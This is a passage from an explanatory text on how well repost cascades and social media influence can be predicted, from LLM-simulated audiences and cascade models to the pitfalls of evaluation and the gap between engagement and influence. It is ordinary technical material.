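Simulated users can also replace the fixed repost probabilities in a cascade simulation. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) places 1,000 simulated users in an artificial network. In each round, a model receives the post and the number of accounts it follows that have shared it, then decides whether to share it too. A second friend's share can therefore have a different effect from the first, unlike in the independent cascade model. But the prompt also tells every user to try to maximise engagement, which the librarian's followers are almost certainly not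 trying to do.

There is little evidence that networks simulated with language models behave like real ones. *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (Qiang, 2025) compared replies in a Reddit news forum with replies generated by DeepSeek. The Reddit network had about 9,000 users and 13,000 links. It included very active members, tight groups and people who replied to each other repeatedly. The simulated network had none of these features, but Qiang built it from 100 separate chains of four users each, so it could not have had them whatever the model wrote.

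Qiang's finding about tone is more informative. In another simulation, DeepSeek was told to stay neutral when replying to a neutral post, but a classifier labelled 26 of its 31 replies positive. In the next round, nearly all the replies were positive. The classifier may have mistaken some ordinary politeness for emotion, and the simulation started from only one post. But if simulated users are this agreeable, they will be a poor guide to the spread of posts that people share out of anger or to mock the author.

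*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using three real cascades of hateful posts. GPT-4o-mini estimates each user's repost probability from a profile, the user's neighbours and the text. Of the models that used profiles, this one came closest to the structural virality of the real cascades and was the only one to distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones. A simpler model with a built-in rule about toxicity did better on the study's toxicity measure. Three cascades are too few to show which approach is better in general.

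### The case for simulated audiences

Defenders of simulated audiences can point out that an author comparing two drafts needs to know only which one will do better on average, not how each follower will react. Simulations are better at predicting that average difference than individual reactions. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites work in which digital twins reproduced average human effects but revealed little about individuals. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that the simulations often got the direction of an effect right but were much less reliable about its size.

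*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports one of the better results. It builds profiles from records of real behaviour instead of demographic facts, and compares the simulated users' choices with the results of 40 past experiments on real customers. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75 to 80% of cases, though with so few experiments the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Using behavioural records from a similar setting mattered most, and 500 profiles worked about as well as a larger set.

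Richer profiles can also help models simulate individuals. In a study by Park and colleagues that Maiorano describes, simulated people based on interviews reproduced participants' survey answers about 85% as consistently as the participants did themselves. This result concerns survey answers, not reposts, but it suggests that the thin profiles in many simulations are part of the problem.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) favours a more cautious approach, using simulations to reduce the number of people in an experiment rather than replace them. Suppose a model predicts that 6% of 10,000 users will click on a post. Researchers then show the post to 500 of them, chosen at random. The model predicted 6.5% for this group, but only 4.5% click. Its prediction for the group was two points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 users is 4%.

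The better the predictions track differences between people, the more this correction can reduce the number of participants needed. If the correlation is 0.2, as with the digital twins, even the best version reduces that number by only about 4%. With a correlation of 0.7, it would reduce it by about half.

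## How predictable spread is, before posting and after the first reposts

A forecast of how far a post will spread can fail because the model lacks information or because the outcome depends on chance. Better models and more data can reduce only the error that comes from missing information. To estimate how much chance matters, Martin and colleagues gave a model as much information about tweets as they could collect, then measured how much of the variation in retweets it left unexplained.

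### Forecasting 852 million tweets

The dataset consisted of tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites, including the *Guardian*, YouTube and Amazon. After spam was filtered out, it contained 852 million tweets by about 51 million users. The model was trained on tweets from the first three weeks of the month, then predicted how many retweets the tweets from the last week would get.

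The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts tweets using a series of questions, such as whether the author has more than 10,000 followers. Its prediction for a tweet is the average number of retweets received by the training tweets with the same answers.

Information about the author helped much more than information about the content:

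| Information given to the model | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Time of the tweet; website and subject of the link | Close to 0 |
| The same, plus the average retweets of earlier tweets with that link | Below 0.05 |
| Author's follower count, accounts followed, number of tweets and account age | Nearly 0.2 |
| The same, plus the average retweets of the author's last 200 tweets | 0.42 |
| The same, but only for the 183 million tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

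Predictions based only on the author's past average were almost as good as those using all the information together. Even with the best result, an R-squared of 0.48, the typical error is still 72% as large as if the model had predicted the same average for every tweet (√0.52 = 0.72).

These results don't show that wording is unimportant. The content information described the linked page, not the wording of the tweet. Some of the effect of good writing is probably already counted in the author's past average, because people who write well tend to get more retweets. Much of the variation in the data is between celebrities and people with 100 followers, while the librarian's two drafts would go to the same followers. Tan and colleagues' matched pairs are better evidence about choosing between drafts.

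### Right on average, wrong about single cases

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, studied 74 million cascades started by 1.6 million Twitter users in the autumn of 2009. The average cascade had 1.14 accounts, including the one that started it, and the median had one. The researchers used each user's record from the first month to predict the average size of that user's cascades in the second, on a logarithmic scale. The largest cascades tended to come from people with many followers and a history of getting reposts.

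Martin and colleagues report that this model explained only about 34% of the variance, although its predictions were almost perfect on average, with an R-squared of about 0.98. Both figures can be true because errors on individual posts can cancel out in the average.

Martin and colleagues take the combination as evidence that part of the error comes from chance. This evidence is weak, because a model that lacks important information can also be right on average. For example, the posts that did unexpectedly well might all have been about an earthquake, and a model with that information could have identified them.

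Bakshy and colleagues also paid people to rate the linked pages. Links that raters found more interesting, or that gave them more positive feelings, were more likely to spread. But the ratings added little to the forecasts when the model already included the user's past success, so a feature can affect spread on average and still be of little use for predicting single cases.

Bakshy and colleagues recommend that advertisers pay many people to share something rather than just a few, because average results are easier to predict than individual ones. Depending on what each person charges, users with average or even below-average influence may be the best value.

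The 0.34 and 0.48 figures are not directly comparable, because the older one is for logarithms of users' averages and the newer one is for the sizes of individual cascades. The rise may therefore not reflect better prediction, although Martin and colleagues had more data and a more powerful model.

### Skill and luck

Martin and colleagues describe success as a mixture of skill and luck. They use "skill" to mean everything about a post and its author that one could in principle know before posting, including the audience, the topic and the timing, and "luck" to mean everything else.

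They measure the share of luck as

F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

S is the size of a cascade and Q is its skill. Var(S) is the variance of all cascade sizes, and Var(S | Q) is the variance among cascades with the same skill. E is the average over all levels of skill. R² is the score of a perfect model, which is given each post's exact skill and the average cascade size at each level of skill.

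Suppose half of all posts are dull and get 0 or 2 reposts, and the other half are good and get 2 or 8, with equal probability in each case. The variance is 1 among the dull posts and 9 among the good ones, for an average of 5. The variance across all posts is 9. So F is 5/9, and even a perfect model has an R-squared of only 4/9, or 0.44. It predicts 1 repost for every dull post and 5 for every good one, and no further information available before posting would improve those forecasts.

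A real model's R-squared isn't enough to determine F, because the model may be missing some of the skill. Martin and colleagues argue that most of their unexplained variance is luck, since adding dozens of topics and other details to the poster's past average barely improved the predictions. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because those details could all be the wrong ones and the model had no data on individual followers' tastes.

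### The ceiling in a simulated Twitter

Martin and colleagues used a simulation, where no information has to be missing. They built an artificial network of 7 million accounts, with about the same spread of follower counts as Twitter, and ran 8 billion cascades through it using essentially the independent cascade model. They defined a post's quality as its reproduction number, R. An R of 0.2 to 0.3 gave an average cascade size of about 3, as in their real data.

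In the first test, every post had the same R. A forecaster who knew this R and each post's author could reach an R-squared of 0.93. The posts differed only in their authors, so knowing the author explained nearly all the variation, and the remaining 7% was luck.

Martin and colleagues next let quality vary. When R averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so that most posts were between 0.17 and 0.23, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact R of every post. They think it fell because some posts now had a higher R, and cascades with a higher R are both larger and more variable. A few large, erratic cascades can account for much of the total variance.

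In a separate test, the forecaster had only a rough estimate of R. With a true R of 0.3, the R-squared was 0.8 when the estimates had a typical error of 20%, and it fell below 0.6 when the error rose to 30%. All the posts in this test had the same quality, so these figures do not continue the fall from 0.93 to 0.60. The test seems to describe a forecaster who takes each estimate at face value, since one who knew that all posts were equally good could ignore the estimates. In practice, quality varies and estimates of it are rough, and Martin and colleagues expect the combination to lower the limit on accuracy further.

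The exact numbers depend on the assumptions of the simulation, which leaves out groups of like-minded friends, crowded feeds and ranking software. Martin and colleagues call their model a "dramatic simplification" and expect only the general pattern to hold in more realistic models.

A more important assumption for influence estimators is that each follower in the simulation decides at random, with the same probability of reposting. Even perfect knowledge of the post and its author therefore cannot reveal *which* followers will repost. If 1,000 followers each have a 0.5% chance, the expected number of direct reposts is 5, and the actual number will typically be off by about 2. If instead five followers repost everything and the other 995 never repost, the average is still 5, but a model given each follower's habits would predict the number exactly.

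Real followers are somewhere in between. An estimator with good repost probabilities for each follower could therefore exceed the simulated ceiling, at least for the first round of reposts, though this does not show that any existing estimator does.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Each post on a real platform has only one history, so nobody can see how it would have done with different luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several histories at once.

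The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands, which they could listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

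Different songs won in different worlds, which should not have happened if success depended only on quality. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were also further ahead of the unpopular ones than in that group.

Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The sorted list is a simple version of a feed that promotes whatever is already popular.

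Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity among the people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market share was the hardest to predict, because a lucky start could turn a good song into a huge hit.

This experiment is better evidence of luck than the variation a model leaves unexplained. The songs, the starting conditions and the kinds of people were the same in every world, so no extra information about them could have predicted which songs would do better in which world. But the experiment measured downloads and had no follower network. It shows that social influence can make success unpredictable, not how much of the variation in reposts is due to luck.

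### Will it double?

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014). They asked whether a Facebook photo that people had reshared *k* times would reach 2*k* reshares.

The sizes of these cascades roughly follow a power law in which about half of the cascades that reach any given size go on to double it. Always predicting that a cascade will double, or always predicting that it won't, is therefore right about half the time at any starting size, so a model can't look accurate by predicting that nothing will spread.

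The data covered 150,572 public photos from June 2013 that had at least five reshares within 28 days. After seeing the first five reshares, a logistic regression predicted whether a photo would reach ten with 79.5% accuracy. Timing was the most useful information:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the reshares and views | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared | 73.0% |
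| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade and of the surrounding network | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

The best single predictor was how quickly the later of the first five reshares came, which correctly predicted whether a photo would double 73% of the time. Photos were also more likely to double if many people saw them quickly, if few views were needed for each reshare, and if the early reshares came directly from the original post instead of forming a chain. The share of positive, negative or social words in the caption was about as accurate as chance, at 49 to 52%.

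Predictions improved as cascades grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten. But the final reshare count of very successful photos was hard to predict early on. The first few reshares were less useful for predicting the final count for photos that eventually got at least 1,000 reshares than for those that got at least 100.

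The overall accuracy also overstates how predictable a post by somebody like the librarian is. About 81% of the cascades came from the pages of companies, celebrities and other public entities, and accuracy for those was above 80%. For photos posted by individual users, it was just under 70%. The librarian's post had three reposts, too few to be included in the study.

### Copies of the same photo

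Fast early growth could simply mean that the photo is good. To check, Cheng and colleagues used image-matching software to find 983 groups of identical photos that different users and pages had uploaded. Within a group, one or a few copies typically got most of the reshares.

They then took ten random copies from each group and used the early reshares to predict which would spread furthest. The model picked the right one 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They also say the right copy was among the model's top two choices "almost all the time", but given the ranking score they report (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.662), this can have happened at most about 78% of the time.

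Timing was again the most useful information. Since the photo was the same, differences in its quality cannot explain why some copies spread further than others. But the differences in spread were not all luck, because some uploaders had much larger audiences than others. Uploading early also helped. For photos with at least ten copies, the most successful copy was twice as likely to be among the first fifth of the uploads as among the last fifth.

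### Reposts that bring more reposts

To forecast a post's final number of reposts, rather than only whether the number will double, researchers often use a *self-exciting point process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. SEISMIC, a 2015 model of this kind, predicts a tweet's final number of retweets from the times of its retweets so far and the follower counts of the people who retweeted it. It does not use the tweet's text.

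The formula for the rate of new reposts is

λ(t) = p(t) × Σ nᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of new reposts per minute at time *t*. The sum covers the original post and every repost so far, where nᵢ is the number of followers who received each one and tᵢ is the time it appeared. The function φ describes how quickly people react, and is high at first and then fades. The *infectiousness* of the post, p(t), is roughly the chance that a follower who receives it will repost it. SEISMIC keeps re-estimating p(t) because people usually lose interest in a post over time.

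In words, the rate of new reposts equals the infectiousness times the number of followers who are reacting at that moment.

Suppose the librarian's next post has four reposts after an hour. The librarian has 1,000 followers, and each reposter has 125. Judging by past posts, 80% of the reactions to the original should have happened by now, along with 40% of the reactions to the newer reposts. That is equivalent to 800 of the librarian's followers and 200 of the reposters' 500 followers having had their chance to repost, or 1,000 in total. Four of them did, so the infectiousness is about 0.4%.

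The equivalent of 500 followers have yet to react, and at a repost rate of 0.4% they should produce two more direct reposts. If future reposters also have 125 followers each, the reproduction number is 125 × 0.004 = 0.5, so each new repost leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 reposts, counting itself. Adding these to the four existing reposts gives a forecast of 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

The method has the same weakness as a simulated cascade when R is close to 1. If future reposters had 225 followers each, R would be 0.9, and the same two direct reposts would grow to 20.

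### Why the two results agree

Martin and colleagues explained less than half of the variance, while Cheng and colleagues' predictions were correct nearly 80% of the time. These results are compatible because the two teams predicted different things at different times.

In the earlier example, a journalist had a 1% chance of bringing the librarian's post 1,000 more reposts, which raised its expected size from 4 to 14. A forecast of 14 will be far off whether or not the journalist reposts it. A day later, the journalist has either reposted it or probably never will, so a forecast of about 1,004 in the first case or about 4 in the second should be close. The later forecast is better because the outcome of the most important random event is already known.

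The questions also require different levels of precision. If a photo has five reshares and ends up with 10,000, a model that predicts 11 is right that the reshares will double, but its prediction is too low by a factor of about 900 as a forecast of the final size.

Cheng and colleagues' model was 55.8% accurate when it used only the photo and caption, which are available before posting. Martin and colleagues also got a low R-squared from content. Shulman and colleagues studied Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter and, according to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), found that the speed of early spread accounted for almost all of the predictability. Predictions became much worse without timing information.

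Early growth can help an advertiser decide whether to keep paying for a post, but it comes too late to help the librarian choose between two drafts. After posting one, the librarian could forecast fairly well how far it would spread, but still wouldn't know how the other would have done. A large publisher can first show both versions to random groups of readers, as Upworthy did, but most authors don't have enough readers for such an experiment.

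### Text, images and graphs in 2026

Recent models can use much richer information than the random forests of 2016. In 2026, Sahu and colleagues tested several of them, including a new model of their own, on discussion threads from Bluesky and three Reddit forums.

The model first turns the text and timing of each reply into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly combines each reply's list with those of its neighbours above and below it in the reply tree, so that the list reflects the surrounding conversation. Finally, it averages the lists and adds information about the original post, including any image.

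The table gives this model's R-squared for the final number of posts and comments in a thread, on a logarithmic scale:

| Source | Before any replies | After early replies | Share of final posts already visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.21 | 0.55 (20 minutes) | 23% |
| Reddit, r/AMA | 0.12 | 0.62 (1 hour) | 27% |
| Reddit, r/Gaming | 0.13 | 0.69 (1.5 hours) | 14% |
| Reddit, r/Futurology | 0.14 | 0.75 (3 hours) | 16% |

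Most of the accuracy comes from the early replies, as it did in 2014, rather than from the sophisticated design. On r/Futurology after three hours, a plain neural network that ignored the reply tree still reached 0.72. The columns are not exactly comparable, because Sahu and colleagues left out threads that ended within the early period.

Before any replies, the model predicted likes much better on Bluesky (R-squared of 0.50) than on r/AMA (0.09). The Bluesky data included the author's follower count and the Reddit data did not, which may explain part of the difference. Once replies were available, removing the timing information hurt forecasts of thread size the most, while removing the text hurt forecasts of likes the most. The wording may therefore matter more for whether people approve of a post than for how large the discussion becomes.

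Somvanshi and colleagues predicted which Reddit posts would go viral without using early votes or any information about the author. They called a post viral if it was in the top tenth of its forum and had a score of at least 100. Their model flagged 19,044 of 118,331 test posts, and 6,079 of those had gone viral. That is a precision of 31.9%, about three times what random flagging would achieve, and the model found 53.0% of all the viral posts. It could give an editor a useful list of candidates, though about two in three would not go viral. The researchers split the posts into training and test sets at random instead of testing on later posts, because they wanted to study how posts relate to the news of the moment, not to forecast the future.

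The highest scores come from Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Relation Modeling with Social Attributes for Social Media Popularity Prediction*. They predict the daily views of Flickr photos and YouTube videos before publication, also on a logarithmic scale. For each new item, their model finds 40 similar ones in a database by comparing text, images, and facts such as the author and category. It then bases its forecast on the new item and the popularity of the similar ones. Removing this search more than doubled the squared error on the larger of two Flickr datasets.

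R-squared is not reported for these datasets, but comparing the prediction errors with the overall variation in popularity gives rough values of 0.88 for the larger Flickr dataset, 0.75 for YouTube and 0.52 for the smaller Flickr dataset. The larger Flickr dataset has about eight photos per user and the smaller one 1.2. A model has more chances to learn a user's usual popularity from repeated posts, so part of the high score may come from the user's past success, as in 2016. The datasets also differ in size and in the facts they record, so this is only a plausible explanation.

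The R-squared of 0.88 that Zheng and colleagues report for predictions before publication can't be compared directly with the ceiling of 0.48 or the simulated one of 0.60, because they predict views, not reposts, and don't say that their test items were newer than their training items. The logarithmic scale alone can also change R-squared greatly. Suppose four posts get 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 reposts, and a model predicts the first three perfectly but expects only 2,000 for the last. Its R-squared is 0.90 on a logarithmic scale but 0.09 on the actual numbers.

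Martin and colleagues predicted the actual number of reposts, not its logarithm, for ordinary posts, most of which get few or no reposts, and tested their predictions on posts from a later week. None of these three studies repeats that test, so they don't show that the ceiling on accuracy has risen. *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, an article in *Science*, called for more standardised evaluation and a better understanding of the limits of prediction. Until researchers run old and new models on the same later posts, a higher score may only mean that the task was easier.

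## How tests overstate accuracy

The design of a test can matter as much as the model. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* demonstrates this with the February 2015 tweets that Martin and colleagues had used, and a simple model that predicts the size of a cascade from its author's past average. The researchers changed only which tweets they included and how they scored the forecasts. Both calculations were correct, but the model left about 60% of the variance unexplained when judged by R-squared on all the tweets, and could pass for "extremely accurate" when judged by AUC on a subset.

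### Training on the future

To test a model, researchers usually set aside some posts at random, train the model on the rest, and measure its errors on the posts they set aside. Suppose the council announces the library closure on 10 March, and for a week posts about libraries get five times their usual reposts. A random split puts some of that week's posts in the training data, so the model can learn that library posts did unusually well and use this to predict reposts for the library posts that were set aside. Someone making a forecast on 9 March would not have this information.

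A model trained on later data than it is tested on can learn things it would not know in real use, which is a form of *leakage*. A chronological split prevents this by training the model on earlier data and testing it on later data.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, compared random and chronological splits for seven early-growth models. In their random test, a model is given the first part of a cascade and predicts its further growth. For the chronological test, they divided the calendar period into four equal windows. They trained the models to predict activity in the second window from activity in the first, and the final test was to predict the fourth from the third.

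The table shows how the squared error on logarithms changed when they switched from the random test to the chronological one:

| Data | Models that did worse | Change in error | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of physics papers | 7 of 7 | +38% to +151% | CasFlow, then CasTemp |
| Twitter hashtags | 1 of 7 | −8% to +10% | CasTemp in both |
| Weibo posts | 3 of 7 | −27% to +55% | CasTemp in both |
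| Product promotions on Taobao | 3 of 7 | −45% to +32% | CasTemp in both |

The 151% increase is the most striking figure, but it comes from physics citations. It is an increase in squared error, which means the typical error grew by nearly 60%. On Twitter, six of the seven models had slightly lower errors in the chronological test.

The models' rankings changed more consistently. On the physics data, CasFlow fell from first place to fifth, while VNOIP rose from sixth to second. CasTemp, Peng and colleagues' own model, stayed first on Twitter and Weibo, but the order below it changed. On Weibo, CasCN fell from third to last, although its results varied a lot from run to run.

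Leakage may not explain the whole gap on the physics data, because the two tests also require models to predict different quantities, and one may be harder to predict than the other. The random test measures time from the start of each cascade, so a model might use a post's first hour to predict the rest of its first day. In the chronological test, a model uses what happened to each active cascade between two dates, however old the cascade is, to predict what will happen by the next date.

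Shared users don't explain the gap either. On the physics data, the user overlap between training and test was 7.2% with the random split and 17.5% with the chronological one. Peng and colleagues also ran a third test that kept the time windows but removed all the shared users. In this test, six of the seven models had lower errors on the physics data than in the ordinary chronological test, and five of the seven had lower errors on Twitter. Removing a source of leakage should not make forecasting easier, so removing these users probably also changed which cascades were left to predict.

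A cleaner comparison would keep the prediction target the same, such as growth between the first hour and the first day, and change only whether the test posts came later than the training posts. It would also test on posts that were not in the training data. By the researchers' measure, all the items in their chronological test data had also appeared in the training data.

### How fast the data change

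A second reason to test chronologically is *drift*, or change in the data over time. Peng and colleagues found that, of the users active in at least one of two neighbouring time windows, an average of only 15.7% on Twitter and 10.1% on Weibo were active in both. The combined drift score, on which 0 means no change, was 0.482 for Twitter and 0.446 for Weibo, the two highest among the four datasets.

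This score averages the turnover of users, the turnover of cascades, and the change in how bursty the activity is. The change in burstiness was below 0.005 on both platforms, so nearly all the measured drift is turnover. The windows were also short, two days for Twitter and one hour for Weibo, and few people repost something every hour.

The figures therefore show that a model will keep encountering users who weren't in its training data, but not that posts began to spread differently from one window to the next. Detecting that kind of drift, such as from X's changes to its ranking weights, may take months of data.

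### Meeting the same post twice

In *The Significance of User Characteristics for Reposting Prediction on X* (2025), Xu, Zhou and colleagues kept the question the same but changed how they split the data into training and test sets. They predicted whether a given user would repost a given post, using 44,014 reposts from the summer of 2022 under 14 popular hashtags. For each repost, they added five similar posts that the same user had not reposted.

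These are the F1 scores of their decision-tree model:

| Test | Text only | Users only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split within a hashtag | 0.742 | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Later reposts under the same hashtag | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.815 |
| A hashtag not used in training | 0.117 | 0.705 | 0.697 |

Predicting a repost every time would score 0.286, and the text-only model scored lower than that on new hashtags. The fall in the second row is probably not due to a shortage of training data, since training on all the earlier time windows, rather than just the preceding three, gave very similar results.

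Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the text-only model learning the vocabulary and subjects of its training topics, which don't carry over to new ones. Repeated posts may also have contributed. If 300 people reposted one post, its text appears in 300 examples. A random split puts about 90 of these in the test data and most of the rest in the training data, so a model can score well by memorizing that people reposted this text. The researchers removed training examples whose pair of sender and recipient also appeared in the test data, but they don't describe doing the same for posts.

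The results don't fully support the study's conclusion that reposting decisions are "largely content-agnostic". By far the most useful of its 303 features was whether the user followed the sender. The posts that a user had not reposted only had to share the hashtag and come from the same 24 hours, so the user may never have seen them. Someone who doesn't follow the sender is especially likely to have missed the post. The model could therefore get many of these cases right by predicting who saw the post, without learning anything about people's tastes.

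The text-only model also had no information about the recipient, so it could not learn, for example, that library enthusiasts, unlike football fans, repost library news. Its failure on new topics is a good reason to distrust high scores from random splits, but it doesn't show that the text is unimportant.

### Recognising the author

Suppose a newspaper's three posts get 90, 100 and 110 reposts, and a librarian's three get 2, 3 and 4. A model that ignores the text and always predicts 100 for the newspaper and 3 for the librarian has an R-squared of 0.99, but it gives the librarian the same forecast for every draft.

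Hiding the author's name doesn't fully solve this, because a model may recognise people by how they write. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) puts all of a user's posts in either the training data or the test data, because posts by one person share a style and vocabulary, and splitting them at random would inflate the scores.

Testing a model on authors who weren't in its training data shows whether it has memorised particular people. But the model may still correctly predict that a new author's post will spread widely because that author has two million followers, which doesn't help in choosing between the author's drafts.

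Comparing posts by the same author removes this advantage too. Tan and colleagues trained a conventional model on unmatched tweets, and it did little better than chance on their matched pairs. People also seem to find matched pairs harder. In an earlier experiment that Tan and colleagues cite, two people judged 202 pairs of tweets not matched by author or topic, and were right 74 to 81% of the time. On the matched pairs, people averaged 61%, though two judges in the earlier experiment are too few for a precise comparison.

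The estimator by Zhao and colleagues has not passed such a test. They used 60% of the posts for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, but did not report splitting them by date. The estimated spread depended strongly on the author's follower count. This is realistic, but it means the estimator could score well when comparing posts by different authors even if it had learned very little about wording.

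### Leaving out the flops

Most posts get few reposts or none, but many datasets exclude such posts. Zhao and colleagues required at least five reposts within their network. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) introduces a collection of Weibo posts about 148 "hot events". Every post in it has more than five reposts, and the average is 270.6.

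Cheng and colleagues used a similar rule in their study of Facebook photos, which included only photos with at least five reshares. But they made their forecasts after seeing the first five reshares.

Someone forecasting from early growth can check whether a post already has five reshares, so they can limit a model tested only on such posts to posts of that kind. But the librarian can't check whether a draft will eventually get five reposts. If a test includes only posts that did, its results don't apply to any group of posts that an author could identify beforehand.

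Suppose 970 of 1,000 posts get no reposts and the other 30 get about 100 each. A model trained only on the 30 will probably forecast about 100 reposts for every post, or about 100,000 in total, when the true total is about 3,000. If the test data also leaves out posts with no reposts, the model's forecasts will look very accurate.

Leaving out posts with no reposts can lower a model's score, because those posts are often easy to predict. Whether filtering raises or lowers the score, the score measures accuracy on posts that are unlike most of what people write.

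Sahu and colleagues apply a less obvious filter by leaving out threads that ended during the observation period. Half an hour after a post, nobody can be sure whether a quiet thread has ended or will revive, so this filter also uses information from the future. It has a larger effect when the observation period is longer. For the Reddit forum on futurology, extending the period from 30 minutes to three hours removed 1,431 of the 9,780 threads and raised the median final size from 14 to 19 posts and comments.

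Some researchers instead keep equal numbers of hits and flops, as Tan and colleagues did to train their conventional model. This inflates precision, just as discarding non-reposters does. A model that detects 90% of hits and labels 10% of flops as hits has 90% precision on such data, but only 22% if 3% of posts are hits.

Even 22% is probably too high, because choosing only the extremes leaves out the middling posts, which are the hardest to classify. An author comparing two reasonable drafts is usually asking about middling posts.

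### Picking the winner on the test data

Researchers often try many models on the same test data and report the best. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models on 200 pairs of posts, and each model's true accuracy is 60%. Chance will move each result up or down by about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 66%, and it will probably fall back to about 60% on new pairs.

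*Prediction and explanation in social systems* recommends dividing the data into three parts. Researchers fit the models on the first part, choose between them on the second, and use the third only once, to measure the chosen model's accuracy. For stronger claims, they should publish their choice of data, model and score before running the test.

### When logarithms favour the wrong post

Sahu and colleagues train and score their models on a logarithmic scale so that a few viral posts don't dominate. But a model can do well on that scale and still be wrong about which post will get more reposts on average.

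Suppose post A has a median of 10 reposts, so that half the time it would get more and half the time fewer. Post B has a median of only 8 but is less predictable. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the reposts is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. If the reposts follow a *lognormal* distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is that standard deviation. This gives:

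- Post A: 10 × e^0.5 ≈ 16.5 reposts
- Post B: 8 × e^1.125 ≈ 24.6 reposts

A model that minimises the squared error on logarithms learns to predict the average logarithm, which here corresponds to the median. It forecasts 10 reposts for A and 8 for B, so it ranks A higher, although B gets about 50% more reposts on average. B's average is higher because B occasionally spreads much further. It has a 4.6% chance of getting more than 100 reposts, compared with 1.1% for A.

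Preferring A is sometimes reasonable, because if the librarian published both, A would do better about 55% of the time. But an advertiser who publishes hundreds of posts and cares about total reposts would do better with posts like B. For 100 posts like B, the model's forecasts add up to 800 reposts, while the expected total is about 2,460.

Multiplying every forecast by the same factor could correct the total, but A would still rank above B. To get the order right, the model would also have to estimate how unpredictable each post is. Real repost counts don't follow a lognormal distribution exactly, since many posts get no reposts, but the same problem can arise whenever the distribution of possible counts has a heavier tail for some posts than for others.

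### What a trustworthy test reports

A sound test of an influence estimator would include the following six things. Zhao and colleagues describe none of them in evaluating their own estimator.

- *A chronological split.* The researchers should state the cutoff date and how far ahead the forecasts reach. *INTENT* (2026), a benchmark based on records of users' actions, shows why both are needed. The same rule for choosing the cutoff left 2 days of later data in one dataset and 377 days in another.
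- *Unseen authors.* Scores for new authors should be separate from scores for authors in the training data, because an estimator may work well only for people it already has records of.
- *Calibration.* The researchers should check both the forecast sizes and the repost probabilities. The test data need the real proportion of non-reposters, even if the researchers discarded most of them for training.
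- *Same-author comparisons.* The estimator should predict which of two posts by one author on one topic spread further. Pairs with small differences should be included, since authors can't know in advance which of their drafts are far apart.
- *A past-success baseline.* An estimator that can't beat the author's usual number of reposts has added nothing to a forecast, however sophisticated its treatment of the text.
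- *Errors on the largest cascades.* These should be in actual reposts as well as logarithms. Even a good model will tend to underestimate the posts that turned out largest, because many of them were lucky, so researchers should also check the posts with the highest forecasts.

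## Why engagement is a poor measure of influence

An estimator could pass all six checks and still reveal little about influence, because they only test how well it predicts reposts. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what people use it to measure. Counting the books in a house is easy and accurate, but it's a poor way to find out how much the owner has read. Similarly, a repost count can be correct but have little construct validity as a measure of influence.

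### Reach times effect

A post's influence depends on how many people see it and how much it changes them:

influence = people reached × average effect per person reached

A post's effect is the difference between what people do or believe after seeing it and what they would have done or believed without it.

The librarian's post about the hearing reached 240 people and brought two of them to it, an average effect on attendance of 0.83 percentage points. Suppose the librarian also posts a photo of the library's cat asleep on the hearing notice. The photo gets 90 reposts and reaches 6,000 people, one of whom reads the notice and goes to the hearing.

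| Post | Reposts | People reached | Average effect | Extra people at the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the hearing | 3 | 240 | 0.83 points | 2 |
| Photo of the cat | 90 | 6,000 | 0.017 points | 1 |

The photo gets 30 times as many reposts, but the text brings twice as many people to the hearing. If the librarian chose the post with more predicted reposts, they would choose the wrong one, even if both predictions were perfect. The photo might well be the better choice if the librarian only wanted people to feel fond of the library, so calling a post influential makes little sense without naming the outcome.

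Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. If a post persuades ten people to support Sunday opening and annoys ten others into opposing it, its average effect on support is zero, even though twenty people changed their minds.

Engagement could still be a useful stand-in for influence if posts with more of it usually had more reach and a larger effect.

### Many followers, few retweets

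Counts that all measure influence should at least pick out the same people. In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*, Cha, Haddadi and colleagues (2010) ranked about 6.2 million active users by the number of followers, retweets and mentions each user received, and called all three "influence".

These are the rank correlations between the counts:

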